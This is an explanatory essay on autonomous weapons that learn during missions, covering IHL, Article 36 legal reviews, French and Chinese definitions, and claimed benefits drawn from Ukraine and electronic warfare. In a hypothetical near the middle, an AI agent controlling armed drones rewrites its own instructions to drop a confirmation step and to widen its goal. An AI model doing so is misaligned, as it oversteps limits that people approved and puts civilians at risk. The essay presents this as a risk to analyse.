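# Self-learning weapons that reprogramme themselves during missions: the operational case against them and the legal constraints on their use

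## Autonomous weapons, machine learning and the law that applies to them

A self-learning weapon is one whose software goes on changing after people have approved it for use. For example, an air force might build a drone to find and destroy radar vehicles. Engineers train its recognition software, testers measure how often it mistakes a lorry for a radar, a lawyer reviews the results, and the air force approves it. A crew then launches the drone on a three-day patrol, and its software begins to adjust to what the sensors pick up, such as mud on the vehicles, camouflage netting and a kind of trailer that was absent from the training pictures. The next day, the drone attacks a vehicle that the approved version would have passed over. The vehicle may be a radar or a water tanker, and nobody chose or checked the change in the software that led to the attack.

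This invented example raises a legal question, whether Monday's approval still covers the weapon flying on Wednesday, and a practical one, whether a commander who intends to obey the law would want such a weapon at all. The change between those days is called in-mission learning, in which a weapon alters its own decision rules or model during a mission without a person approving the change. Some authors call this "online" or "in situ" learning.

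### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes the process in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or radio signals, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon does not choose the specific vehicle it attacks, or exactly when and where it does so.

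As a result, the human decision to use force comes earlier. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out that the user has to base that decision on assumptions about the circumstances when the weapon strikes. In return, armed forces get a weapon that can react faster and operate where the enemy has cut communications. In 2021 states had no agreed definition of these weapons. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, they agreed on basic elements of one in September 2026, in talks under a United Nations weapons convention.

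A weapon can be autonomous without machine learning. A land mine fits the ICRC's definition, and so does the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that warships carry against incoming missiles. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, often with essentially deterministic software. An engineer can write the rule for such a gun by hand: fire at any object that approaches the ship above a certain speed on a collision course. Anyone with access to the code can see what the gun will do.

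Armed forces have also mostly kept these weapons within narrow limits. The ICRC reports that they are generally used against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. A human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the exception, and states wrote separate treaties about them because of their record.

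### Training a model and running it

Engineers use machine learning for tasks that hand-written rules handle badly, such as telling a radar vehicle from a water tanker in a grainy picture. A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters (most are also known as "weights"). It can be written as f(x; θ), where x is an image from the drone's camera, θ is the full set of parameters, and the output is a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the image resembles a radar vehicle.

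Training is the process that sets θ. The developer feeds the model thousands of images that people have labelled, and a formula called the loss, L, measures how far the model's scores fall from the labels. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here ∇L, the gradient, gives how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The algorithm repeats this step many thousands of times. No one writes down the resulting rule, and it is hard to read off the parameters afterwards.

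Running the model on a new image produces a score and leaves θ unchanged. A model is frozen if the weapon only runs it during a mission, without changing θ. A frozen model's scores still vary from image to image, and it may score an unfamiliar image very badly, but it ordinarily gives the same image the same score each time. Test results for a frozen model therefore remain evidence about the weapon in the field, provided that field conditions resemble those of the test.

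In-mission learning removes that link. Suppose the drone attacks whenever the score exceeds 0.80. A picture of a tanker under netting first scores 0.62, so the drone does not attack. After a few hundred updates in flight, the same picture scores 0.85, and the drone attacks. Only θ has changed, while the threshold and the orders have stayed the same. Nobody labelled the new pictures during the flight, so the software had to use some signal of its own as the measure of success.

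Most AI systems do not work like this. Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, distinguishes static systems, which learn from a fixed set of data, from "continual learning" systems, which keep updating after deployment, in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Between the two lies a common practice that matters a good deal for the argument, between-mission retraining: engineers collect data from a mission, train a new version on it, and people test and approve that version before anyone uses it. The weapon improves, but a person has approved each change. (A weapon's software can also alter things other than parameters, such as a stored map or an order of priorities, and it takes some care to decide which of those alterations amount to reprogramming.)

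### The rules on attacks and the review of new weapons

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to a war may fight. Three of its rules bear on every attack:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilian objects or at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: attackers may not launch an attack if they should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
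- Precautions: those who plan and carry out attacks must do everything feasible to avoid civilian harm, or at least to keep it to a minimum.

These rules do not mention autonomous weapons, but they apply whatever the technology. They also bind people, and the ICRC insists that human commanders and combatants must judge whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement, even when a machine carries out some of the technical steps.

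States party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, must also assess new weapons long before any attack. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon "to determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that applies to that state. This assessment, usually called a legal review, can lead the state to reject the weapon or set conditions on how its armed forces may use it.

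As a treaty rule, Article 36 binds the parties to the Protocol, of which the ICRC (2024) counted 174. The United States and Israel are not parties, but Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that both still carry out reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has stated that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which would also bind non-parties. Israel praises reviews as the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons but does not call them a customary duty.

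The ICRC also argues that states have a duty to review new weapons because all parties to the Geneva Conventions promise "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. Buchan agrees that a state can hardly ensure respect for the law if it fields weapons without checking them, but considers this duty narrower than Article 36, since it requires a check only before the weapon reaches the battlefield and only against IHL. This seems right, and the check before fielding is the important part for a weapon that learns, because the problems arise after fielding.

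Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct weapons reviews, far fewer than the number bound by Article 36 to do so. Others may conduct them in secret, but many of the states bound by Article 36 probably do not comply with it. Those states would have to review a weapon that changes itself before they had a working procedure for weapons that stay the same.

### Who does what before an attack

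Several people handle a weapon between its design and its use in an attack, and one person or office may fill more than one role. The developer designs the drone, chooses the training data and trains the model. The tester measures how well the drone performs under stated conditions. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, requires tests of both hardware and software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). That policy may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

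The legal reviewer compares this evidence with the law. Countries do this differently, and *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) collected accounts from nine governments. Belgium had a permanent commission of six, chaired by a legal adviser and including a military doctor. It always asked for the manufacturer's technical description and could run its own tests. Germany's reviewers normally received a statement of the weapon's intended use, actual effects, reliability and remaining risks. Dutch reviewers had approved very few weapons without conditions, and the conditions became binding instructions for the armed forces. Reviewers must be able to follow how the developer trained a model and what the tests showed, though they need not be engineers. Buchan adds that this is difficult with neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern image recognition,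 because even the developers cannot always explain an output.

The commander decides whether to use the weapon in a given operation and sets the mission parameters, which are limits such as the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon's authorised objectives are what the commander has approved it to achieve within those limits. The operator activates the weapon and, where the design and the radio link permit, watches it and can call it off. The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy expects commanders and operators to be trained in what the system can and cannot do under realistic conditions, and expects the interface to be easy for trained operators to understand.

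The commander relies on the reviewer's conditions, which are based on the tester's figures, which describe the drone when it was tested. If the drone then learns to attack a different type of vehicle, the paperwork no longer describes the weapon, even though it is still in order. Areej, in the Homeland Security News Wire piece, imagines an adaptive weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one after such a change, and lists the people who might have to answer for it, each of whom could blame another: the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model, and the authority that certified it.

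### Whether such weapons exist

Nobody has publicly documented a fielded weapon that learns during its missions. Public sources from 2025 and 2026 do contain good evidence of weapons that select targets with the help of AI, along with some manufacturers' language that suggests more learning than the weapons actually do.

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Outlook India, reported that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that its software then selected a specific target, apparently the propane tanks. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage. A month earlier, a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, had described ten "Terminator" drones that lost their communications link, whether by design or not, and then found and attacked Russian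 soldiers by themselves. That account rests on his word. Areej, who discusses both incidents in the Homeland Security News Wire piece, states that neither shows AI adapting to battlefield data.

Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that, in a Swedish test in January 2026, a drone ranked possible targets and struck one, but within limits that people had set, including a map they had drawn. Autonomous weapons by definition choose targets within a fixed area, and a frozen model is enough for that.

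In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The official presumably meant newer software, since the Phalanx has done roughly that for decades. The remark is of limited help because it concerns who selects targets and leaves open whether the software changes. According to American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April, future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

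Lockheed Martin, which makes the Aegis combat system that links radars and weapons on US Navy warships, says in *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) that Aegis "learns from every mission", but the process it describes is retraining between missions. Crews' mission data goes to a Lockheed Martin centre ashore, where specialists analyse it with machine-learning tools and produce an updated file of weights that helps the radar tell real threats from false alarms. The company says this work used to take weeks and now takes hours, with largely automated testing.

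Lockheed Martin and the Navy, however, are working to move the processing aboard the ship so that Aegis could update itself in what the company calls almost real time. The company does not say whether a person would approve each new set of weights before the ship relied on it. Without that approval, Aegis would no longer be a system that people retrain very quickly, but one that learns during the mission, in the part of the software that separates threats from false alarms.

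The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred, since armed forces keep such details secret and wreckage reveals little. A recovered chip shows that a drone could run a model. To show that the model had changed in flight, an investigator would need its parameters from both before the launch and after the crash, and only the side that launched the drone is likely to have both.

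## Which changes count as a weapon reprogramming itself

Comparing a drone's parameters before launch and after a crash would reveal only one kind of change. Whether the drone attacks also depends on other things, and its software could alter most of them in flight. In simplified form, the drone attacks an object when

f(x, m; θ) > τ and the object falls within B

As before, f scores the current picture x using the parameters θ. The new symbol m stands for whatever the drone has stored since launch, such as earlier sightings. The threshold τ is the score an object has to exceed, 0.80 in the earlier example. B stands for the mission parameters the commander has set. The goal does not appear in the formula. In a learning system, the loss L represents the goal, because L determines which changes to θ count as improvements.

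The table orders the possible changes, from those that testers can examine in advance to those that replace what people approved.

| Kind of change | Example in a radar-hunting drone | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, new inputs | A tanker under netting scores 0.62, a bare one 0.20 | x |
| Stored observations, fixed model | The drone records where it saw a radar and returns there | m |
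| Choice among approved settings | At dusk the drone switches to a night-time model that people have tested | θ or τ, from a fixed list |
| Parameter updates, fixed goal | The drone retrains its recognition model on pictures from the flight | θ |
| Target criteria or mission limits | The drone adds fuel lorries to its target list or extends its patrol area | τ or B |
| The goal itself | The drone stops hunting radars and sets out to halt all traffic | L |

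Parameter updates, changes to target criteria or mission limits, and changes of goal count as in-mission learning if the weapon makes them without a person's approval. A frozen model that reacts to a new picture is not learning, even if it reacts wrongly. Switching between approved settings is not learning either, because people have tested each setting and the rule for choosing between them. Switching is excluded only if the list is short enough to test. A drone with forty settings that each take ten values has 10^40 combinations, which is too many to test, so approving the whole list would mean very little.

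Stored observations are harder to classify. A drone that records a radar's position and returns to it is using a fact, under a rule that testers could try out beforehand. If the drone instead stores the conclusion that vehicles under netting are usually radars, that conclusion works as a rule, because it affects how the drone treats vehicles it has not yet seen. Whether a stored item counts as reprogramming should depend on what it does, regardless of where the software keeps it.

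### What the update rule describes

The update rule that trains a model before a mission, θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old)), can also run during one. Researchers call one family of such methods test-time adaptation, and *Evo-Memory* (2025) describes its purpose as letting a model adjust when conditions in use differ from those in training. The software has no labelled pictures in flight, so it has to calculate the error from a substitute. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) mentions a method called TTRL that uses a majority vote, treating the model's most frequent answer as the right one.

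A drone could do something similar by treating every object that scores above 0.5 as a confirmed radar. Suppose it does this with the tanker under netting, which scores 0.62, and adjusts only an offset that raises or lowers the scores of all objects together. With the usual logistic formula and measure of error, each step adds η × (1 − score) to the offset, where η is the step size. If η is 0.02, the first step adds 0.0076 and hardly changes the score. After about 260 steps on similar pictures, the tanker scores 0.85 and the drone attacks it. The score of an ordinary lorry rises from 0.60 to 0.84, so the drone would attack that too, although it never trained on a picture of one.

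Of the changes in the table, the rule describes only parameter updates. A frozen model never runs the update step, and storing observations does not change θ. Switching between approved settings may replace one tested θ with another, but it does not use a gradient. The rule also does not cover the threshold or the mission limits, unless the developer has included them in the values it may adjust. If the goal changes, the same rule can keep running, but it then reduces a different error.

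How a change is made is a poor guide to its effect. In the example, the drone would attack the same vehicles whether the offset was shifted or the threshold was lowered from 0.80 to about 0.54 with the model left as it was. An engineer would record the first change as a parameter update and the second as a change to the target criteria.

Some production weapons already adjust their own parameters in flight, in software that plays no part in choosing targets. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is an American kit that turns unguided bombs into guided ones. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Robust Adaptive Control for the Joint Direct Attack Munition* (2019) describes a flight controller that Boeing researchers developed for it. The controller compares the bomb's motion with a reference model and adjusts itself when the two diverge, for instance because the bomb's mass differs slightly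 from the expected value. In the laser-guided version, which went into production, the adaptive part engages only if the bomb begins to deviate from normal behaviour.

The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Adaptive Flight Control of Missiles* (2020) describes two ways to build such a controller, indirect and direct. An indirect controller estimates the missile's physical characteristics during the flight and uses them to set its own parameters. A direct controller adjusts its parameters to improve performance without making these estimates. No person approves each adjustment, so in form this is a parameter update under a fixed goal. But the adjustments only help the bomb steer towards a target that people have already chosen. The finding that no publicly documented weapon learns during its missions therefore applies to the software that finds and selects targets. Judging a claim that a weapon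 reprogrammes itself requires knowing which function changes as well as how it changes.

### Optimising the means and modifying the behaviour

Legal writing on weapons that learn also sorts these changes into optimisation and modification. A weapon optimises when it finds a more efficient way to reach the same goal, and it modifies its behaviour when the change goes beyond efficiency. In the standard example of optimisation, a weapon whose task is to locate and shoot targets learns from experience to aim slightly ahead of a target at a certain distance and speed, and to fire at a certain moment. It has become better at the same task. On this view, people can accept some unpredictability in how the weapon behaves because they still know what it is for.

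The distinction matters because a gun that learns to lead its target is much less worrying than one that learns to select a different target. The JDAM controller clearly counts as optimisation. But a better way of hitting the target can still change who is at risk. Suppose a weapon's measure of success counts only hits on military vehicles. It learns that stationary vehicles are easier to hit, and that lorries tend to stop at fuel stations and markets, so it begins to hold its fire on the open road and shoot when a lorry parks. Its goal has not changed and its hit rate has gone up, but there are now civilians next to the target.

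Even the change in the aiming example can alter what a miss hits. A shot that falls short of a moving lorry lands on road the lorry has already passed, while a shot aimed too far ahead lands on whatever the lorry is approaching. Better aim should also mean fewer misses, so the total danger may well fall, but that depends on the road and can't be judged from the weapon's hit rate.

The same legal writing answers this with a further condition: an improvement counts as optimisation only if it does not raise the risk of unlawful behaviour. A weapon that locates and shoots would then have to be incapable of learning to attack closer to civilians than its reviewers had assumed, even where that would destroy more targets. (Learning that goes beyond the condition would call for a new legal review.)

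This preserves the distinction, which now depends mainly on the effect on civilians and little on the contrast between means and goal. The new version is better but much harder to apply. Anyone can check whether a weapon still has the task of locating and shooting, but checking whether its latest change in behaviour puts more bystanders in danger requires information about places and people the weapon may not have encountered yet. The developer would have to build that check in before launch or leave it to somebody during the mission.

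### The French definition of a fully autonomous weapon

France has gone further than most countries in treating self-modification as the defining feature of the weapons it rejects. At the UN talks in 2019 it described lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as fully autonomous systems that can define or alter the framework of their own mission without human validation, and that use lethal force without any human control. The French Defense Ethics Committee, a defence ministry body of military officers, officials, doctors and academics, made the point more precise in its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021).

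The committee defines a LAWS by two abilities. Its makers have enabled it to change "its own rules of operation", especially those on attacking targets, in ways that go outside the framework set for its use, and it can compute a decision to act when no human commander has assessed the situation. The committee advised France not to use, make or export such weapons, which it contrasted with partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS). Commanders may assign a PALWS even the tasks of identifying, classifying and engaging targets, but only within limits of time and space and under set conditions, and the weapon must contain safeguards against failure and misuse. The framework for each mission covers the target, those limits, other constraints and the rules of engagement, which are largely the same things the mission parameters cover.

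It is less clear whether a PALWS may learn. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), a member of the committee, writes in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* that these weapons "cannot change their own rules of operation". Yet the committee's opinion allows a PALWS to carry machine-learning software that can change its rules, or those of another PALWS, during a mission, as long as the chain of command prevails. The two statements are consistent only if a PALWS differs from a LAWS by staying within its framework. A drone that retrained its recognition model within fixed limits could then remain a PALWS, while one that rewrote those limits would be a LAWS.

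The French Defense Ethics Committee was also uneasy about learning inside the framework. As an example of good practice, it cited keeping machine learning off-line so that people retain control over the data and the changes. Its formal guideline is looser and calls only for clear conditions on continuous learning during a mission. The committee also allowed that in exceptional cases a commander might accept a weapon overriding its specifications, so it wanted technical and organisational safeguards to maintain the boundary between the two categories. Jeangène Vilmer summarises the guideline more strictly, as requiring human involvement before a weapon uses what it has learned in a mission to program new tasks.

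The committee reprinted a stricter definition from the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre. A "semi-autonomous" system does not modify its programming, its tactical libraries, its rules of operation and engagement, or its mission without human intervention. This would rule out even parameter updates made without human intervention. A "fully autonomous" system may change all of these on its own, possibly through unsupervised learning, and is not subordinate to the chain of command. According to the French position, no such system existed. This definition is so extreme that it leaves a wide gap between the two categories, and a drone that retrained its own model but still obeyed an order to return would fit neither.

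The committee also recorded that some experts regard "modifying its own programming" as a contradiction in terms, since a person must have programmed the ability. Strictly, they are right. The update rule is ordinary code that stays the same throughout the flight, and an engineer with a complete record of the drone's inputs could in principle work out every later value of θ. But nobody has that record when the weapon is approved, so the people who chose the update rule did not choose the values it produces. "Reprogramming" is a fair word for this, provided it does not suggest that the weapon has a will of its own, a misunderstanding the committee wanted to prevent.

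A more common criticism is that the French definition is too narrow. By rejecting only fully autonomous weapons, France may be giving up something no armed force wanted while making partially autonomous weapons seem respectable. Jeangène Vilmer takes this seriously, but replies that the committee meant to bring rigour to the debate and that a weapon does not become acceptable merely because it is classed as partially autonomous (a PALWS). This is a fair account of the committee's motives, but it does not change the definition's practical effect. By his own account, the Israeli Harop, a munition that circles an area before attacking, and the American drone ship Sea Hunter would both count as partially autonomous, and so fall outside what France rejects.

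China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) defines an even narrower category. It lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon: lethality, no human intervention during the whole task, no means of stopping it, indiscriminate killing, and "evolution". Evolution means that the device learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations. The paper proposes banning weapons that have all five characteristics, so a weapon that can be switched off would fall outside the ban however much it learned. The legal site Lawfare, discussing a Chinese position paper with almost the same list, warned that such a ban could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising other autonomous weapons. This criticism applies more strongly to China's definition than to France's, because France's does not require a weapon to be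 indiscriminate or impossible to stop.

### Definitions that ignore learning

Most other definitions are based on what the weapon does without a person and do not mention whether its software changes. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, compares several of them, including the American and UN versions. All of them describe a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, calls the capacity to select a target the "definitional core".

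The UN text developed along these lines. The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covered a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person has set the target's parameters. In a later debate, according to a United Nations transcript, Nigeria's delegate praised the proposed wording as functional and technologically neutral. The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and its chair told delegates that the characterisation was meant to last, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A definition tied to one technique, such as machine learning, would probably become outdated.

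Under these definitions, whether a weapon learns has no bearing on whether it is autonomous. The Phalanx gun is an autonomous weapon although it learns nothing. A targeting aid that retrained itself every hour would fall outside the definition if a person chose each target, even if nobody understood why its recommendations had changed. The French committee observed that part of what the joint doctrine centre calls "semi-autonomous" is "autonomous" for the ICRC.

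The two approaches deal with different problems, so neither is a mistake. Selecting and engaging targets concerns who decides on an attack, while self-modification raises the question of whether the weapon in use is still the one people approved. A weapon can raise either problem alone, but the weapons that matter most here raise both. A broad definition is the better basis for general rules on autonomous weapons, because a weapon with a frozen model can also kill the wrong people. However, it needs a separate provision on learning to address the second problem.

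### Four hard cases

When a drone detects an air-defence battery and plans a new route around it, it normally adds the battery to its stored map and uses a fixed, approved planning method to find the best path. This is not reprogramming, although the new route may take the drone over a town and put different people at risk if it crashes. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a later opinion by the same ethics committee, lists programs that propose safer routes through hostile areas among the ordinary military uses of AI. But if the drone leaves its permitted area to avoid the battery, it has changed a mission limit, however well it planned the route.

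A new response to jamming, in which the enemy drowns a radio or navigation signal in noise, could fall into several categories. A drone that loses satellite navigation and switches to a tested camera-based method is choosing among approved settings. If it tunes its receiver by trial and error until the signal returns, it is updating parameters that affect its communications but not its choice of targets. That resembles the JDAM controller and seems tolerable for the same reason. The French doctrine centre would still object if the drone saved the result as a new tactic, since "tactical libraries" are on its list of things a semi-autonomous system may not alter. The change becomes serious if the drone learns that the best response is to attack the source of the jamming. If jammers were not on its target list, then regardless of what its engineers call the feature, the drone has changed its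 target criteria.

Lowering the confidence threshold is technically the smallest of these changes, because only one number changes and the model stays frozen. But it changes the target criteria for every object the drone sees from then on. It would also pass a careless test for optimisation, since a drone that attacks at 0.54 will destroy more radars than one that waits for 0.80. The change is harmless only if the drone is choosing from a list of thresholds that people have approved in advance for stated conditions, such as one value for open desert and a higher one near roads. In French terms, a drone that set its own threshold would be changing its rules on target engagement. It would count as a LAWS if the framework had fixed the number and the drone could also act without any human assessment of the situation.

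The last case involves a language model, a type of AI that produces text in response to text. Its input includes standing instructions, known as a prompt. An agent is a program that lets such a model act, for instance by sending commands to other software. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes agents that adapt during a task by using the model's input text as working memory, without changing the model's parameters. In a method called Reflexion, which *EvoTest* (2025) uses for comparison, the agent writes down why an attempt failed and adds the note to its prompt for the next attempt. EvoTest itself revises the prompt, along with the memory, various settings and the routines for using tools. These are research systems, not weapons, but the technique does not depend on what the agent controls.

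Suppose such an agent directs a group of armed drones. After several targets escape, it writes itself an instruction to stop waiting for a second sensor to confirm a sighting. Its model is frozen, and the instruction is saved in a text file. The instruction is stored as an observation would be, but it changes the target criteria because it governs how the drones treat every vehicle they meet afterwards. If the agent instead rewrites "destroy the radars" as "stop the enemy using this valley", it has changed the goal. Both changes are in-mission learning, but a rule that prohibited only changes to a model's parameters would not cover either.

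Inspecting the parameters after the mission can also miss changes that were made and then undone. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists memory rewriting and small-scale retraining among the changes an agent can make while it carries out a task. In one method from the survey of self-evolving agents, the agent finds an input it is unsure about, generates a practice example, temporarily updates its parameters, and then resets them. A weapon built this way could attack with a model that nobody had approved and land with the same parameters it had at take-off.

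## The military advantages claimed for learning during a mission

Testing provides less assurance about a weapon that can change itself during a mission. Advocates reply that a weapon that cannot change will soon fail, because nobody can collect all the right training data in advance. The security magazine Intersec (2022) makes this argument about electronic warfare, the contest to use radio and radar signals and deny them to the enemy. It argues that such systems meet conditions no laboratory can reproduce, so they should learn on the spot, where learning is "most beneficial and most needed".

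In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, the lawyer Shin-Shin Hua (2020) extends the claim to weapons that choose targets. Hua argues that a machine that learns "on the job" adapts far better to uncertain surroundings and can find solutions that people would miss. Hua also argues that developers may one day be able to program a learning weapon to minimise civilian harm, in which case a blanket rule requiring human approval before each attack could lead to more deaths. Hua's main example is weak support for learning during a mission. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, mastered the board game Go by playing against itself in training, and a weapon trained the same way in a simulator could fly with a model that no longer changes.

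### Tyres on tanks

At the Future of Warfare and the Law Symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts worked through a scenario in which one side has weapons that recognise targets by themselves. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors no longer recognise them as military objectives. The first side updates its software, but the enemy keeps changing its methods of deception, so each update may soon be out of date. Colonel Andrew McKee, a US Army lawyer, and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, who teaches law at West Point, describe the scenario in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. They conclude that forces need to update such weapons in the field, sometimes "in hours, not weeks or months", and propose ways to make legal reviews faster.

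Covering a tank with tyres works because a recognition model can identify tanks only from patterns in its training pictures. If a bare tank scores 0.92 and the same tank under tyres scores 0.30, a drone with a threshold of 0.80 flies past it, even if a human observer would recognise it immediately.

In the scenario, however, people can solve the problem by writing and approving a software update. In-mission learning would help only in the hours before the update arrives. Those hours could matter a great deal, since an enemy that saves the trick for the first morning of an offensive needs it to work only that long.

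A drone would lack the information to close this gap by itself. The self-training rule in the earlier example treats only objects that score above 0.5 as confirmed targets, so the drone learns nothing from a tank that scores 0.30. To correct its mistake, the drone would need separate evidence that the object is a tank, such as the heat of its engine or the sight of it firing. But a developer who can fit a heat sensor can also train the model to use it before launch.

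### The pace of change in Ukraine

McKee and Colclough say Ukraine is where their scenario is coming closest to reality. An analysis by a French parliamentary committee found that each side takes an average of six weeks to counter new technology, according to CityNews' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026). Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American research organisation CNA, gave a range of two weeks to three months for new drones and defences against them, the think tank CEPA reports. David Petraeus, a former CIA director and an admirer of Ukraine's arms industry, says its software updates arrive in less than a week and its hardware changes every few weeks (Dagens' *Ukraine's drone surge hits Russian forces and oil industry hard*).

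Weapons that fall behind can become ineffective. Artem Belenkov, chief of staff of Ukraine's Nemesis drone brigade, described a batch of drones that had been effective in 2023 but reached the brigade in 2024. The brigade flew them about 50 times, and none got past the front line, according to Realtid's *Drönare stöper om västerländska arméer*.

These figures are often quoted to support faster adaptation, and they do, but they provide little evidence about whether a weapon has to adapt during a mission. Suppose the enemy introduces a new trick every six weeks. If engineers take a week to respond, the drones are out of date for about 17% of the time. If they take six hours, the figure falls to 0.6%, which is all that in-mission learning could still remove. This calculation favours retraining because it treats every hour as equally important, when an attacker will choose when to strike. Even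 so, most of the gain comes from cutting the response time from months to days, which people can do.

Many of the changes were also physical. When Ukraine learned to detect Russian drones by sound and shoot them down with heavy machine guns, the Russians flew them 400 metres higher, out of range, as a former Latvian security adviser recalls in the CityNews article. In November 2025, Russian armoured forces advanced near Pokrovsk in thick fog, which blinded ordinary cameras, and Ukraine responded by fitting thermal cameras to many of its drones (Gândul's *Dronele termice de pe frontul ucrainean, semnal de alarmă pentru NATO*).

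Russia then raised its launches of jet-powered drones from about 350 in June 2026 to 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began to shoot down fewer drones, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*. Defence24's *Race for the skies* reports that Ukraine's original requirement for interceptor drones, issued in April 2024, was to engage targets flying at up to 150 kilometres an hour. Software that learns cannot fix an interceptor that is too slow.

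Radio links are different, because software can change them quickly. Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs the Ukrainian jammer maker Kvertus, writes in Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones* that Russia keeps shifting frequencies and updating its control protocols, which makes older jamming methods less and less effective. Engineers have made their most detailed case for in-mission learning in this field.

### Unfamiliar radar and jamming signals

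A combat aircraft usually carries a library of enemy signals, called a mission data file. A receiver compares each incoming signal with the library, and the aircraft warns the pilot or starts a suitable countermeasure. This fails if the signal is not in the library. Armed forces keep some radar settings off the air in peacetime so that nobody can record them. Rohde & Schwarz's *Improving the Capabilities of Cognitive Radar & EW Systems* lists these "wartime reserve modes" among the main problems for fixed libraries. Modern radars that generate their signals in software can also produce an almost unlimited number of new ones.

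*Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation RAND, examined how the US Air Force updates these libraries. It drew on interviews in 2021 with the people who collect and analyse the signals and those who write and test the new software. Even in the best case, an unscheduled update for one known threat took weeks or months. Updates to an aircraft's main flight software typically took nearly two years, and testing an update for the F-16 fighter usually took 12 months. Some of these times may have improved since the interviews.

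Vedula and colleagues compared these times with how quickly different threats require updates. An update that takes a year or more may be good enough for an old radar that rarely changes, but aircraft fighting the most advanced air defences would need new information in real time or within a few minutes. The study therefore recommends working towards "cognitive electronic warfare", in which aircraft learn and reprogram themselves in flight. It argues that aircraft will need this ability on board because those that survive deep in defended airspace may have no support aircraft nearby and no way to consult analysts at home.

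Karen Haigh, an engineer who has written a textbook on the subject, makes the strongest case for learning during a mission. In *Cognitive RF Systems*, Haigh (2026) defines a cognitive system as one that learns after deployment and argues that surprise is normal in the radio spectrum. A single transceiver can have more than 1,000 adjustable settings, and an aircraft may observe a rare radar mode only once before its crew is killed. On an earlier panel, Haigh said that new emitters can be lethal in under a minute (Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*).

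Large neural networks cannot learn from one example in flight, as Haigh acknowledges, so she proposes to split the model:

f(x) = softmax(W h(x))

Here h is a large network that turns the signal x into a list of features. W is a small table of weights that turns those features into a probability for each type of signal, and the softmax formula makes the probabilities add up to 1. Engineers train h before the mission and then freeze it, so the aircraft retrains only W. With 512 features and ten types of signal, W holds 5,120 numbers, while h may hold millions.

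This is a form of bounded learning, meaning in-mission learning within fixed limits that the learning process cannot alter. Freezing h restricts which features the model can detect, but a new W can still change a signal's classification from "civilian" to "threat". That mistake may disrupt an airport's radar if the system only jams, and could destroy the radar if the system also passes targets to a missile.

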